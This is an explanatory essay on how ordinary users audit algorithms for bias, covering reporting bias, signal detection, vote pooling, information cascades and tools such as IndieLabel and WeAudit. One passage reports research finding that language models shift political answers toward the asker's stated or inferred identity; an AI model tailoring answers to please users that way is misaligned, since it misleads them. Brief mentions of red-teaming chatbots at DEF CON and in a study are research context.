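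Tests that don't show the suspected bias are as informative as those that do, but only if people publish them. Suppose 200 users each test one random pair on a fair system, and 100 get the result they suspected. If all 100 post their results but only 25 of the others do, the system will appear to favour one group 80 per cent of the time. A shared list that users join before testing would show that 75 results were missing.

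Finally, users can record the entire path that led to a result, including the searches that found nothing and the posts they opened. Few people will do this by hand, but Wu and Xian propose a tool, MapMyFeed, that would automate much of it on platforms with personalised recommendations.

MapMyFeed has three parts. Prompts help a user set a goal for the audit and think about how relevant the recommendations are, how the system might work, and what would change if some feature were different. A browser extension then logs what the user sees and does, including views, clicks, likes, saves, shares and follows. A live dashboard summarises the audit and lets the user compare the results with other people's combined results.

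The 2024 paper presents a design but no test results. Wu and Xian planned laboratory experiments, interviews and surveys, followed by long-term studies of people using the tool in daily life. Robertson's extension had already shown that volunteers' browsers can record exposure and choices separately on a search engine. But only a comparison with users who don't have the prompts and dashboard could show whether these features lead people to sounder conclusions.

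The log would be most useful for the problem of self-trained feeds. If diet videos made up 5 per cent of a feed before the user first opened one and 60 per cent a week later, the user would know that the growth followed their clicks. The log could not show what the feed would have contained if the user had ignored those videos. To learn that, the user would need a second account that starts in the same state and never opens a diet video. A browser extension would also miss activity in a phone app.

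## Individual bias in noticing and judging harm

Even a complete log of what a user saw and did would not show how the user interpreted it. Two people can look at the same page of wedding photographs and send in different reports. One may notice that every couple is a man and a woman, and the other may not. Both may notice this but infer different causes, such as a choice by Google or a shortage of other pictures online. Or they may agree about the pattern and its cause but disagree about whether it is bad enough to call harmful.

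An organiser who receives only the final reports cannot tell these differences apart, yet they call for different responses. A second set of pictures for comparison might help someone who overlooked the pattern, but it would do little for someone who saw it and thinks a search engine should show whatever is most common.

### What people notice

People can miss even an extreme racial pattern in training data. For *Racial Bias in AI Training Data* (2025), Chen, Jang and Sundar showed people photographs that had supposedly trained an AI system to recognise emotions. In one version, all the happy faces were white and all the unhappy faces were Black. According to Penn State's *Most users cannot identify AI bias, even in training data*, the three experiments had 769 participants, most of whom reported no bias. Black participants were more likely than white participants to report it, but often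 did so only when the unhappy faces were Black. Most people began to suspect bias only when they saw the finished system make more mistakes with Black faces.

The researchers asked whether the system treated every racial group equally. Some participants may have noticed the pattern in the photographs without inferring that it would affect the system's results.

### How 23 users looked for bias

DeVos and colleagues observed users' reasoning much more closely in a three-stage study of 23 people between November 2020 and February 2021. In the first stage, each participant spent about an hour searching Google Images while thinking aloud. The researchers assigned five searches that they expected to return skewed results: a librarian, a thug, a person nagging another, a beautiful woman and a wedding. Participants then chose their own searches.

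In the second stage, 22 of them kept a diary for 14 days. For each suspected harm, they submitted a screenshot, a description, and an explanation of who might suffer. In the third stage, groups of three to five people met in four workshops to discuss a selection of these reports.

The diaries produced 160 reports, 74 from everyday use and 86 from deliberate searching. Participants gave a reason for thinking the behaviour harmful in 126 reports, and 84 reports contained some indication that an algorithm was responsible. Only 77 contained both. The researchers had encouraged people to send in cases they were unsure about and paid them five dollars for each of their first six reports, so the total doesn't show how often people come across harm.

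Participants' experience often led them to problems that others had missed. The researchers had chosen the wedding search partly because it returned few same-sex couples, but participants also pointed out that it left out disabled people. A participant who identified as plus-size noticed the narrow range of bodies in pictures of a "group of people". Another participant saw that Facebook suggested the reaction "beautiful" only for stories that featured a woman, a feminine figure or a pet. In one workshop, a participant with an autistic child in the family explained that if searches about disability return mostly wheelchairs and canes, they could mislead relatives trying to understand a child's symptoms.

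Eleven participants drew on their own identity and eleven on what they had learned from people they knew. DeVos and colleagues suggest assigning users to audits based on such experience. Recruitment also limits which harms an audit can find. Half as many men as women took part, although the researchers invited every man who filled in the screening form. Nobody who applied described themselves as "very conservative", and a group with different politics might have found different problems.

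### Folk theories and confirmation bias

Eighteen of the 23 participants voiced a folk theory, which is a user's own account of how a system works. Four believed that Google deliberately chose which kinds of people appeared, six thought that the algorithm was neutral and merely reflected its data, and eight thought that it targeted them individually. A folk theory can be correct, and it gives the user something to test. Someone who blames personalisation might repeat the search from another account, whereas someone who blames the supply of photographs has little reason to.

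Folk theories cause errors when users don't test them fairly against the evidence. Confirmation bias is the tendency to seek, attend to and remember evidence that fits what one already believes. DeVos and colleagues saw participants search for a term because they expected a certain bias, then conclude on little or no evidence that they had been right. But five participants were surprised not to find a bias they had expected. One of them thought a search for "cooking" would show mostly women, and decided that the results were fine. The study is good evidence that users sometimes confirm their expectations too easily, but it was too small and informal to show how often.

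Participants also drew opposite conclusions from the same kind of evidence. After noticing one or two pictures of a certain type of person, some decided that the group was under-represented and the search was biased, while others took such pictures as proof that the search represented everyone.

A user can't judge whether a small count shows bias without deciding what a fair result would be. Suppose a search for "professor" returns 20 pictures, two of them of women. If half the results should be women, a fair random selection would include two or fewer only about once in 5,000 tries. If the results should match a profession that is one-fifth women, it would do so about once in five tries. This result is strong evidence of bias by the first standard and almost none by the second. Participants disagreed about which standard was right. One said the search should show only white men if all firefighters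 were white men, while others wanted varied results whatever the real proportions.

Seven participants used the search results to judge what reality was like. One saw many women in the results for an occupation and concluded that it was "a predominantly women's field". People who do this cannot detect skewed results, because they have no separate standard to compare them with.

Some participants in the study may have disagreed because they saw different pictures, not because they judged the same pictures differently. After searching for pictures of a beautiful woman, one participant said that all races were represented, and another said that nobody had a different skin tone. They had searched separately and could choose their own keywords.

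### The same pictures, rated by 2,179 people

Showing everyone the same pictures is a fairer test of judgment. Kingsley, Zhi and colleagues (2024), in *Investigating What Factors Influence Users’ Rating of Harmful Algorithmic Bias and Discrimination*, did this with American participants recruited through Prolific, a website for paid research. Each participant saw four screenshots of image searches in random order. Three came from searches that earlier research had criticised: one showed only men (search terms "doctor" or "professor style"), one only heterosexual couples ("weddings" or "romantic couples"), and one only white people ("babies" or "CEO"). The fourth showed trees or flowers.

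Participants rated each screenshot on a seven-point scale from "totally unharmful bias" to "totally harmful bias" and explained their ratings. They also answered questions about their identity, experience of discrimination, friends and family, and knowledge of bias and algorithms.

Kingsley and colleagues had 2,179 participants, but their abstract gives the number as 2,197, probably because they swapped two digits. Of the 2,221 people who completed the survey, they excluded 7 who failed an attention check, 13 who had seen one of the cases before, and 22 who gave poor-quality answers. All their statistical models use the remaining 2,179.

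The table gives the share of each group who rated the pictures somewhat, very or totally harmful.

| Participants | Only men | Only heterosexual couples | Only white people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marginalised gender | 69.1% | 41.6% | 74.5% |
| Other participants | 45.2% | 23.5% | 56.0% |
| Marginalised sexual orientation | 67.1% | 47.2% | 75.9% |
| Other participants | 56.5% | 27.7% | 61.6% |
| Marginalised race | 54.9% | 27.6% | 62.9% |
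| Other participants | 61.6% | 35.2% | 66.2% |

Kingsley and colleagues then adjusted for the other characteristics they had measured. Participants of marginalised genders had 1.56 to 1.89 times the odds of giving a higher harm rating, depending on the pictures. Participants of marginalised sexual orientations had 1.25 to 1.84 times the odds. People who had experienced more everyday discrimination also gave higher ratings, as did those with friends or relatives of a marginalised gender or sexual orientation. Familiarity with algorithms made no significant difference.

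Participants of marginalised races did not give higher harm ratings than white participants, and they rated the pictures of couples slightly less harmful. Controlling for experience of discrimination might have hidden an effect of race, as with credit history in the Apple Card inquiry, but the unadjusted shares in the table don't show higher ratings either. Kingsley and colleagues tentatively suggest that growing publicity about discrimination has made people of all races more sensitive to it.

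Kingsley and colleagues' estimates cast doubt on their conclusion that awareness of societal bias makes people rate biased results as more harmful. For all three kinds of pictures, people who called themselves "not very aware" gave higher harm ratings than those who called themselves "very aware". Either the labels are in the wrong order or awareness does not work as the researchers describe.

Participants' written explanations help separate what they noticed from what they considered harmful. The researchers analysed 324 explanations, including 108 from people who had rated the pictures unharmful. Of these, 31 thought the results were diverse enough, often because they had looked at race and overlooked gender or sexual orientation. Another 10 acknowledged that some groups were less represented but said the search reflected society. A further 47 judged the search as technology that had returned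 relevant pictures. A checklist might have helped the people who considered only race, but those who thought the search should mirror society had already noticed the gap and applied a different standard.

### Thresholds and discrimination

A group that gives higher harm ratings may be better at recognising harm, or it may have a lower threshold for calling something harmful. Psychologists separate these possibilities with signal detection theory, which measures a person's threshold separately from their discrimination, which here means the ability to tell two kinds of cases apart rather than unfair treatment.

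Suppose users rate how bad each case feels on an arbitrary scale and report every case that they rate above a personal threshold. Ratings are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, and average 0 for harmless cases and 1.5 for harmful ones. Ana reports anything above 0.5, while Ben reports only cases above 1.5. Cleo has the same threshold as Ana but is less sensitive to the difference between harmless and harmful cases, so her ratings of harmful cases average only 0.5.

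| User | Threshold | Harmful cases reported | Harmless cases reported | Discrimination (*d*′) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 0.5 | 84% | 31% | 1.5 |
| Ben | 1.5 | 50% | 7% | 1.5 |
| Cleo | 0.5 | 50% | 31% | 0.5 |

An auditor cannot observe feelings but can calculate discrimination from the two shares:

*d*′ = *z*(share of harmful cases reported) − *z*(share of harmless cases reported)

Here *z* converts a share into a position on the bell curve, measured in standard deviations. For Ana, this gives 1.0 − (−0.5) = 1.5, and for Ben it gives 0 − (−1.5) = 1.5. Ana and Ben distinguish harmful from harmless cases equally well, even though Ana catches many more harmful cases. Ben and Cleo catch the same share of harmful cases, but Cleo flags more than four times as many harmless ones.

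If Ana and Ben each examine 1,000 cases, of which 100 are harmful, their different thresholds lead Ana to submit about 362 reports and Ben about 110. Of Ana's reports, 84 (23 per cent) identify harmful cases, compared with 50 (45 per cent) of Ben's. Ana's reports are more useful for discovering faults if someone else will check them, while Ben's are more useful to a developer who has time to read only a few. Someone who judged the system by the number of reports would conclude that Ana's was three times as bad as Ben's, even if they had used the same one.

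Kingsley and colleagues' main results cover only pictures that earlier research had criticised, so they cannot be used to tell whether a group has a lower threshold for calling pictures harmful or is better at distinguishing harmful pictures from harmless ones. Among participants of marginalised genders, 69.1 per cent rated the pictures of men harmful, compared with 45.2 per cent of other participants, a gap of about 0.62 standard deviations on a normal curve. Suppose 7 per cent of the other participants had also rated some harmless pictures harmful. About 20 per cent of the marginalised group would have done the same if the gap came entirely from a lower threshold, but only 7 per cent if it came entirely from a better ability to distinguish the pictures.

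Ratings of the trees and flowers could have provided this comparison, but the paper doesn't report them. These pictures may also have been too easy to judge, since hardly anyone is likely to call a picture of a tree harmful, whatever their threshold. Even a clear difference in thresholds would not show that either group was mistaken, because signal detection theory treats the auditor's list of harmful and harmless cases as correct.

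### What expectation can do by itself

People's expectations can change their opinion of a system even when the system stays the same. In *The Illusion of Control*, a 2018 study, Vaccaro and colleagues gave people a Twitter feed with a slider that was supposed to adjust how popular the posts were. People liked the feed better when they had a control, whether it worked or just shuffled the posts. When the results were not what they expected, they often blamed themselves.

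The original effect was about one point on a seven-point scale. *Placebo Effect of Control Settings in Feeds Are Not Always Strong* (Hsu, Koshy and colleagues, 2025) reports a much smaller effect in a larger test. The researchers randomly assigned 762 Americans to a feed with a working slider, a placebo slider, a button that only swapped the top two threads, or no control. The largest average difference in satisfaction between any two conditions was equivalent to 0.13 points.

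Fewer than a third of participants used the slider. Those who used it, whether or not it worked, were probably slightly more satisfied than those who didn't. Hsu and colleagues attribute this to expectation, since the swap button and a randomly ordered feed had no clear effect. But the people who chose to use a slider may have differed in other ways. The original result may also partly reflect a real benefit, because participants in that study saw only ten posts at a time and moving the slider showed them new ones. Together, the studies suggest that expectation probably affects satisfaction with a feed, but less than the original result implied.

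Expectation has a clearer effect on whether people see political bias in a chatbot. DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026), in *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities*, had 2,144 Americans talk with ChatGPT about an economic misconception they held. Some were randomly assigned to first read a warning that ChatGPT's training data favoured the party they opposed. The chatbot's instructions were the same with or without the warning, but both Democrats and Republicans who read it were more likely to say afterwards that the chatbot was biased against their party.

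The strongest warning also reduced the chatbot's effect on people's opinions by 28 per cent and led them to write and argue more. A chatbot replies to what the user writes, so these users probably received somewhat different answers. An auditor who starts out suspicious may therefore collect different evidence, as well as judge the same evidence more harshly.

Users can also change a chatbot's answers by saying who they are. Törnberg and Schimmel (2026), in *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor*, gave six language models 500 survey questions on which Democrats and Republicans differ most. When the asker gave no identity, each model's answers were closer to those of Democrats on 70 to 77 per cent of the questions. That range fell to 14 to 43 per cent when the asker claimed to be a conservative Republican, and rose to 85 to 93 per cent when the asker claimed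 to be a progressive Democrat.

This tendency to adapt to the user is called sycophancy, and it can hide the bias a user suspects. A conservative who mentions his politics while testing a chatbot for left-wing bias may find less of it than someone who doesn't. Leaving politics unstated doesn't make the test neutral either. When Törnberg and Schimmel asked the models which answer an unidentified asker wanted, the models chose the one Democrats prefer 75 per cent of the time.

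Chatbot users also disagree about what counts as bias. *Bias, Accuracy, and Trust* (2025) reports interviews with gender-diverse users of ChatGPT. Most of the examples they gave were stereotypes, especially about gender, but some people included ChatGPT's unprompted corrections of slang. One participant said that what is "unfair to me may be fair to you".

### Comparison, blinding and harmless items

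Comparison helps users notice patterns and gives them a baseline. Fourteen participants in DeVos and colleagues' study made comparisons without being asked to. One searched for "good neighborhood" and then for "bad neighborhood". *Adaptive Generation of Bias-Eliciting Questions for LLMs* (2025) made the comparison systematic by putting the same question to a chatbot about different groups, three times for each, and showing raters summaries of the answers side by side. Raters could answer "no difference", and they judged separately whether the chatbot had shown bias or had only discussed bias in society. Comparisons like this can miss harms that don't differ between groups, such as an answer that insults all of them equally.

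Blinding means hiding information that might influence a judgment, such as which company made a system. *Label Over Logic?* (2026) supports blinding because it found that labeling a comment as written by a person or an AI influenced how people judged its reasoning, even though the participants often used AI and knew a good deal about it.

To study political slant, Westwood, Grimmer and Hall showed 10,007 Americans anonymous answers from 24 language models and asked them to compare the answers in pairs. According to Polarization Research Lab's *Model Slant dashboard shows how American partisans view LLMs* (2025), both Democrats and Republicans perceived nearly all the models as leaning towards the Democrats. Harrison (2025), in *Popular AI Models Show Partisan Bias When Asked to Talk Politics*, adds that Republicans perceived a stronger slant. Both parties rated the models from Elon Musk's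 company xAI as the second most left-leaning, although xAI advertises its commitment to unbiased output. Some people might have judged xAI by its reputation if they had seen the models' names.

Blinding removed the effect of the brand but not the difference between the parties, because people could still react to the content. Hall acknowledges that an answer can seem neutral without being correct. In an everyday audit, users cannot blind themselves to inputs they typed, but they can ask someone else to judge the outputs without saying which result they expect.

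Known harmless items let an organiser estimate each user's threshold, but they are hard to choose. Pictures of flowers are so obviously harmless that they reveal little, while pictures of people may contain a bias the organiser has overlooked. The organiser also needs quite a few of them. If Ana and Ben each judged ten harmless items, and the organiser classified anyone who flagged two or more as having a low threshold, each would have about a one in seven chance of being misclassified.

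### Every instruction primes the auditor

The simplest remedy seems to be neutral wording, such as asking users to describe what they see and what else might explain it, instead of asking them to find gender bias. In one of DeVos and colleagues' workshops, participants thought about the information they were missing only when the report form prompted them to. However, neutral wording does not erase existing expectations. In *AI enhances our performance, I have no doubt this one will do* (2023), participants used a sham AI system that did nothing, and they expected it to help them even after the researchers had described it negatively.

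DeVos and colleagues object, more basically, that any support for user auditors primes them to some degree. Priming means that something people have just seen or heard influences what they notice or think next. Participants in their study, after searching for "thug" as instructed, went on to try "criminal" and "police". Training examples and suggested tasks can steer users towards some kinds of harm, and towards the concerns of some social groups, at the expense of others. If everyone receives the same examples, they share the resulting error, and combining their judgments does not remove it. Even asking users what they expect can strengthen the expectation, which is why Hsu and colleagues chose not to ask.

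The objection is correct, but instructions can still be useful. Users without instructions are still influenced by their folk theories and whatever they have recently read. Priming can also help when the aim is to find out whether a fault ever occurs, because it directs attention to places where the fault is likely. It is more of a problem when the aim is to estimate how common the fault is.

An organiser can measure the effect of priming by assigning instructions at random. Suppose half the users first see examples of gender bias, and then all of them judge the same mix of harmful and harmless cases. If the examples raise the share of harmful cases reported from 50 to 69 per cent and the share of harmless ones from 7 to 16 per cent, *d*′ stays at about 1.5, and the examples have only lowered users' thresholds for reporting. If reports of harmful cases rise to 69 per cent but reports of harmless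 ones stay at 7 per cent, *d*′ rises to about 2, and the examples have made users better at recognising the harm.

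## Combining the judgments of many users

Even with well-worded instructions, someone has to decide which users' judgments to believe. An organiser can pool the judgments statistically, let the users discuss them, or hand them to experts. Pooling cancels mistakes that users make independently. Discussion can bring out reasons that a vote would not show, and experts can check reports against records that users never see. All three methods can lead the organiser to discard correct reports.

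### Majority voting

Suppose eleven people judge whether a chatbot's answer is harmful. Each is right 70 per cent of the time, and none of them influences another. The majority is right if at least six of them are, which has a probability of

Σₖ₌₆¹¹ C(11, *k*) × 0.7ᵏ × 0.3¹¹⁻ᵏ ≈ 0.92

where C(11, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* people from eleven. Three such judges would be right together 78 per cent of the time, and 101 would almost never be wrong. Mathematicians call this Condorcet's jury theorem, after the eighteenth-century philosopher who worked it out.

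The theorem requires that each judge be right more than half the time on the case in question, not just on average. Suppose that a quarter of the screenshots leave out the part of the conversation that explains the answer, such as the user's earlier instruction to play a conspiracy believer. Each judge is right on only 10 per cent of these cases and on 90 per cent of the others, which still averages 70 per cent. But the majority of eleven is now right only 75 per cent of the time, and adding a thousand more judges would not help, because the majority is almost always right about the complete screenshots and almost always wrong about the rest.

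### Estimating how reliable each judge is

A majority vote gives every judge the same weight. In 1979, the statisticians Philip Dawid and Allan Skene published a way to estimate how much weight each judge deserves when nobody knows the right answers. One of their examples was a group of anaesthetists who had assessed the same patients.

The method starts with a guess at how likely each case is to be harmful, such as the share of judges who flagged it. It then estimates the share of harmful cases that each judge flags (*h*) and the share of harmless cases that the judge flags (*f*). Each case counts as partly harmful and partly harmless, in proportion to its probability. Suppose five cases have probabilities of 0.9, 0.8, 0.6, 0.2 and 0.1 of being harmful, and a judge flagged only the first and third. The estimate of *h* is (0.9 + 0.6)/2.6, or 58 per cent, and the estimate of *f* is (0.1 +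 0.4)/2.4, or 21 per cent.

The method then uses these numbers to update the probability for each case:

odds of harm = *p*/(1 − *p*) × the product of one ratio per judge

Here *p* is the estimated share of all cases that are harmful. A judge's ratio is *h*/*f* if the judge flagged the case and (1 − *h*)/(1 − *f*) otherwise. The new probabilities give new estimates for the judges, and the two steps alternate until the numbers stop changing.

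Ana, Ben and Cleo from the previous section show the effect of the weights. Ana flags 84 per cent of harmful cases and 31 per cent of harmless ones, Ben 50 and 7 per cent, and Cleo 50 and 31 per cent. One case in ten is harmful.

| Who flags the case | Majority vote | Probability that it is harmful |
|---|---|---|
| All three | Harmful | 78% |
| Ana and Ben | Harmful | 61% |
| Ben and Cleo | Harmful | 23% |
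| Ana and Cleo | Harmful | 21% |
| Ben alone | Harmless | 12% |

Two flags out of three can therefore be fairly good or rather weak evidence, depending on who raised them. Ben's flags count for a lot because he seldom flags anything harmless.

The method assumes that every case has one true label and that judges make mistakes independently, at rates that don't change from one case to the next. It isn't given the true labels, so it picks the labels that best explain which judges agree with each other. If two judges out of ten recognise a kind of harm that the other eight miss, the method is likely to estimate that those two often flag harmless cases, and it will give their other reports less weight as well. If several judges share the same wrong theory, the method will overestimate their reliability because they agree. An organiser can reduce these problems by including some cases whose labels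 are known from other evidence, such as a price that a screenshot confirms.

### One user's judgments, extended by a model

Many users' judgments can be pooled to predict those of one particular user, rather than to produce a single verdict for everyone. IndieLabel, which Lam and colleagues built for end-user audits, works this way. They tested it on Perspective API, a system that scores how toxic a comment is. Publishers such as The New York Times have used Perspective API to flag comments for human review or reject them automatically.

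According to Stanford HAI, the user first rates about 20 comments on a five-point scale from "not at all toxic" to "extremely toxic". The comments cover the whole range, with extra ones near the border between toxic and acceptable, where opinions are hardest to predict. A model then takes about 30 seconds to predict how the user would rate a much larger set of comments. It uses collaborative filtering, a technique also used to recommend films, to learn from people with similar ratings among those who labeled the toxicity system's training data.

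The user then chooses a topic, often a list of related words, and sees a chart of where Perspective API differs from the predicted ratings. After reading the underlying comments, the user picks examples and writes a report for the developer. An audit of several topics takes about half an hour.

Seventeen people without technical training tried the tool. They found problems that experts had already documented and some that had received little attention. Perspective API missed veiled forms of hate that perpetuate stigma, and it flagged slurs that marginalised communities had reclaimed. The participants sometimes disagreed. Some objected to a slur for people with intellectual disabilities only when it was used as an insult, while others thought the word had no place in their community.

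The model's mistakes could easily outnumber the real disagreements it is meant to find. Suppose Perspective API's verdict differs from a user's on about 5 per cent of comments, and the model wrongly predicts the user's verdict 10 per cent of the time, both where the two verdicts differ and where they match. The chart would then show disagreement on 0.05 × 0.9 + 0.95 × 0.1 = 14 per cent of comments, and about two-thirds of those would be prediction errors.

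Users can catch these errors when they read the comments and find that they agree with Perspective API's verdict. But they will not see the tenth of real disagreements that the model wrongly predicted as agreement. Such omissions are probably most common for users with unusual views, since few of the original labelers would have shared those views. To estimate how often Perspective API makes a certain kind of mistake, a user would therefore have to label a random sample by hand.

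In *Anyone Can Audit! Users Can Lead Their Own Algorithmic Audits with IndieLabel*, Lam, Pan and colleagues announced a public version of IndieLabel that sends reports to an open database of AI faults.

### Checking what failure reports have in common

Many users may blame a fault on the same cause and all be wrong. Cabrera, Druck and colleagues (2021), in *Discovering and Validating AI Errors With Crowdsourced Failure Reports*, studied this problem with a model that detects whether a person in a photograph is wearing glasses and was right more than 99 per cent of the time. They showed crowdworkers photographs that the model had got wrong and collected 163 explanations of why it had failed.

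They also built a tool called Deblinder, which picks out common phrases in the reports and places related ones close together on a map. Ten people experienced in machine learning used it to propose explanations for the failures. Seven suggested that the model struggled with thin, clear or rimless frames, and five suggested dark or tinted lenses. This agreement is weaker evidence than it seems because all ten had read the same reports.

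The reports also contained only failures, which one of the ten did not realise at first. Suppose the model misses the glasses of one wearer in a hundred, whatever their frames, and 30 per cent of wearers have clear frames. Among 10,000 wearers there would be about 100 failures, about 30 of them involving clear frames. The reports would often mention clear frames, although the frames had no effect on the failure rate.

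Deblinder offers two ways to test such an explanation. The developer can run the model on new photographs of people with clear frames. One failure in a hundred would match the model's usual error rate, while ten in a hundred would be strong evidence of a problem. The developer can also edit a photograph to darken the frames and see whether the model's answer changes. Editing helps when something else could explain the failures. In the researchers' example, everyone with clear frames might also have worn them low on the face.

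Cabrera and colleagues then retrained the model with 673 extra photographs, many showing clear frames or partly covered faces. For comparison, they retrained it with 644 ordinary photographs of people with and without glasses. The targeted photographs gave better results at almost every size of training set, although the benefit shrank as the set grew. This suggests the participants had correctly identified kinds of photographs that were scarce in the original data. Because the researchers added several kinds at once, the experiment doesn't show which explanation was right.

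### How online discussion divides the work

In a public discussion, nobody assigns the tasks of proposing explanations and testing them. Li and colleagues examined how people divided the work in 17,984 tweets about four cases: Twitter's image cropping, the Apple Card, ImageNet Roulette, and Portrait AI. ImageNet Roulette was an art project that labeled people's photographs to expose bias in a well-known training dataset. Portrait AI was an app that redrew photographs as European paintings and often made people of color look white.

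| What the tweet did | Twitter cropping | ImageNet Roulette | Portrait AI | Apple Card |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proposed an explanation or a test | 6% | Under 1% | Under 1% | Under 1% |
| Offered evidence | 10% | 52% | 73% | 4% |
| Passed on news or information | 5% | 31% | 18% | 85% |
| Added social or technical context | 8% | 3% | 1% | 11% |
| Reacted, usually with emotion | 69% | 13% | 8% | Under 1% |

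Software trained on 1,800 hand-coded tweets assigned most of these labels. It was 88 per cent accurate, so the smallest figures are unreliable, but the large differences are more informative. In the Apple Card case, only about 90 of 2,408 tweets offered evidence, and most of the rest passed on news or other information. Someone following the discussion could have read hundreds of tweets about the card without finding a new case.

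The people who tweeted most rarely had the tweets that spread furthest. In three of the four cases, only one account was in the top ten both for number of tweets and for likes and retweets. Li and colleagues argue that short emotional tweets are valuable because they attract attention and so put pressure on companies and regulators. That is plausible, but it also means popularity determines which evidence most people see.

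Discussion can also improve the evidence. In the cropping case, one user suggested darkening Mitch McConnell's face and lightening Barack Obama's, which would test skin tone more directly than comparing two men who differ in many ways. People also combined parts of each other's theories and suggested new tests.

However, discussion cannot supply facts that nobody recorded. In the workshops that DeVos and colleagues ran, groups could not choose between explanations for another user's report because they lacked context, such as the search history and advertising settings behind the YouTube example. More participants would have suggested more explanations without helping the group rule any out.

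### How shared posts produce shared errors

Users who read each other's posts are not independent judges. Suppose people post their opinions about a system one after another, and each has a private impression that is right 70 per cent of the time. Each person gives every earlier post as much weight as their own impression, and follows their own impression if there is a tie. If the first two posts agree, the third person will post the same opinion regardless of their own impression, and so will everyone after that. If the first two disagree, they cancel out, and the next two people are in the same position as the first two.

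The first two posts are both right with probability 0.49 and both wrong with probability 0.09. The discussion will therefore settle on the wrong answer with probability

0.09 / (0.49 + 0.09) ≈ 0.16

Economists call this an information cascade. Eleven people who judged separately and then voted would be wrong 8 per cent of the time, less often than a thread of any length. Real users defer to each other less than this, and some post evidence as well as opinions. But a thousand people who agree in a thread may still have contributed only two independent judgments.

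Examples can also influence where people look. In *WeAudit*, Deng, Wang and colleagues (2025) asked 45 students to look for harmful output from Stable Diffusion, which generates pictures from written prompts. Their WeAudit website let the students compare the pictures from two prompts side by side, browse examples from expert audits, and see which topics other users had reported. One student viewed an example comparing "professional hairstyles" with "unprofessional hairstyles", then immediately submitted a report on professional and unprofessional headshots.

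Students who viewed more examples submitted more reports for each prompt they tried, with a correlation of 0.77. The examples may have taught them what to look for, but students could also easily find more biased pictures by copying prompts already known to produce them. Race and gender made up 69 per cent of the tags for affected groups, but 12 of the 45 students said that seeing what others had covered encouraged them to explore neglected topics. One looked for harm to disabled people because the site had marked that topic as underexplored.

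The simplest way to prevent a cascade is to collect each person's judgment before showing them anyone else's. Users can then discuss the case and vote again. If the organiser keeps both votes, a later reader can see whether people changed their minds because of new evidence or because they learned what the majority thought.

### What companies do with the reports

Many user reports eventually reach a company's staff, who have logs and code that users lack. Deng and colleagues studied 12 practitioners at nine technology companies, and all 12 said that user reports were hard to combine and interpret. One explained that a team doing ordinary labeling work would throw out the answers of a person who contradicts everyone else, but in an audit that person may be the only one who recognises the problem. The practitioner gave the example of "auditor number 39", who finds a sample offensive when nobody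 else does.

Staff also face pressure to turn the reports into numbers. One practitioner could offer only "a complex story" when developers asked what percentage of users thought their recommendations were bad. A product manager called this "distracting and counterproductive".

Eight of the 12 practitioners said that companies give priority to some users over others. One said that if a group of researchers from a major institute and one community college student each raised concerns about a product, the business team would have to put the researchers first, and called this a matter of "yelling power". Another said that business teams sometimes ignored reports from people outside the product's target audience. These decisions don't depend on whether a report is correct, so better evidence may not be enough to change them.

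Even well-intentioned experts set different priorities. In *Who Does What in AI Auditing?*, Park, Barreto and colleagues (2026) gave four practitioners the same audit results for a shopping chatbot. One started with the most frequent type of failure, and another put severity ahead of frequency. A third prioritized privacy, fairness and policy violations, which their team would escalate no matter how rare they were. A user whose report gets no response therefore cannot tell whether reviewers disbelieved it or ranked it below something else.

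### Verification by a second crowd

The 45 students who used WeAudit wrote 164 reports. Deng and colleagues then hired 84 crowdworkers to judge whether each report was clear and whether they could understand why its author found the pictures harmful. On average, 80 per cent of the crowdworkers said they understood the harm.

This figure measures how understandable the reports were. It doesn't mean that 80 per cent of them were correct, or that Stable Diffusion often produced such pictures. When few checkers understood a report, the reason they usually gave was that it was unclear. An organiser who asks checkers for their reasons, as WeAudit did, can return an unclear report to its author instead of rejecting it.

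In a few cases, every member of the research team understood the harm but most of the checkers did not. The researchers suspect that the people who wrote these reports belonged to marginalised groups with few members among the checkers. If one person in ten would recognise a certain harm, a panel of five randomly chosen checkers has a 59 per cent chance of including nobody who would, and less than a 1 per cent chance of including the three needed for a majority.

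WeAudit also had a discussion forum, where 17 students posted 62 comments. Industry practitioners who reviewed the results found the comments especially useful for disputed reports because they showed why people disagreed. Several also wanted to prioritize reports that had surprised other users, partly because a surprising result could attract media attention if someone posted it on Twitter. Deng and colleagues point out that this serves the company's interests more than those of the people harmed. Prioritizing surprising reports would also give less attention to harms that many people already take for granted.

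### Bias bounties and AI assistants

A bias bounty offers prizes for finding harmful behaviour. For its 2021 contest, Twitter released the code of its cropping algorithm, so judges could run an entry's test themselves instead of relying on a screenshot. According to Lam and colleagues, some successful entries came from people with no expertise in machine learning. Later contests have been larger. At one, held at the hacker conference DEF CON, more than 2,000 people attacked chatbots from companies including Meta, Google and OpenAI. Contestants look for the most striking failures, so the results don't show how common those failures are.

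AI tools now help users search for failures, judge them and write reports. Park and colleagues asked 71 students to find failures in a shopping chatbot, once without help and once with three AI assistants. One assistant suggested messages to try, another flagged possible failures in the replies, and the third drafted the report.

| | Without AI help | With AI help |
|---|---|---|
| Messages sent | 248 | 310 |
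| Messages that students counted as successful attacks | 11 (4%) | 51 (16%) |
| Replies that students rated as high or critical severity | 35 (14%) | 133 (43%) |
| Median length of a report | 16 words | 52 words |

The students may have found more failures with help, or they may have become more willing to call something a failure. Park and colleagues acknowledge that their study cannot separate these explanations, because success depended on the students' own verdicts. If experts had judged all the replies without knowing which students had used the assistants, their verdicts could have shown whether the chatbot really failed more often.

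The students seem to have adopted some of the assistants' judgments. The second assistant flagged 275 of the 310 replies, and the students chose the same category of failure for 96 per cent of those. They submitted 150 of the 160 drafted reports unchanged. They did not accept everything, since they counted only 51 messages as successful attacks. But they rated more than twice as many replies as high or critical in severity, which suggests that they often kept the assistant's rating even when they did not think the attack had succeeded.

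If all users consult the same assistant and it mistakes a harmless recommendation for a safety risk, dozens of them may submit well-written reports of the same nonexistent fault, and a reviewer could take their agreement as confirmation. To guard against this, the organiser can record each user's verdict before showing the assistant's. The researchers' dashboard for practitioners already shows both verdicts when they differ. It also includes failed attempts, so practitioners can see how many times users tested each behaviour.

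### What reviewers wrongly discard

Reviewers usually find out when they accept a bad report, because someone tries to fix the fault and cannot find it, but they seldom find out when they reject a good one. Suppose a company receives 1,000 reports, of which 100 describe real faults. Its reviewers accept 100 reports, and 70 of those are real, so the other 30 real faults are among the 900 rejected reports. The reviewers were right about roughly 97 per cent of the reports they rejected, but they missed 30 per cent of the real faults.

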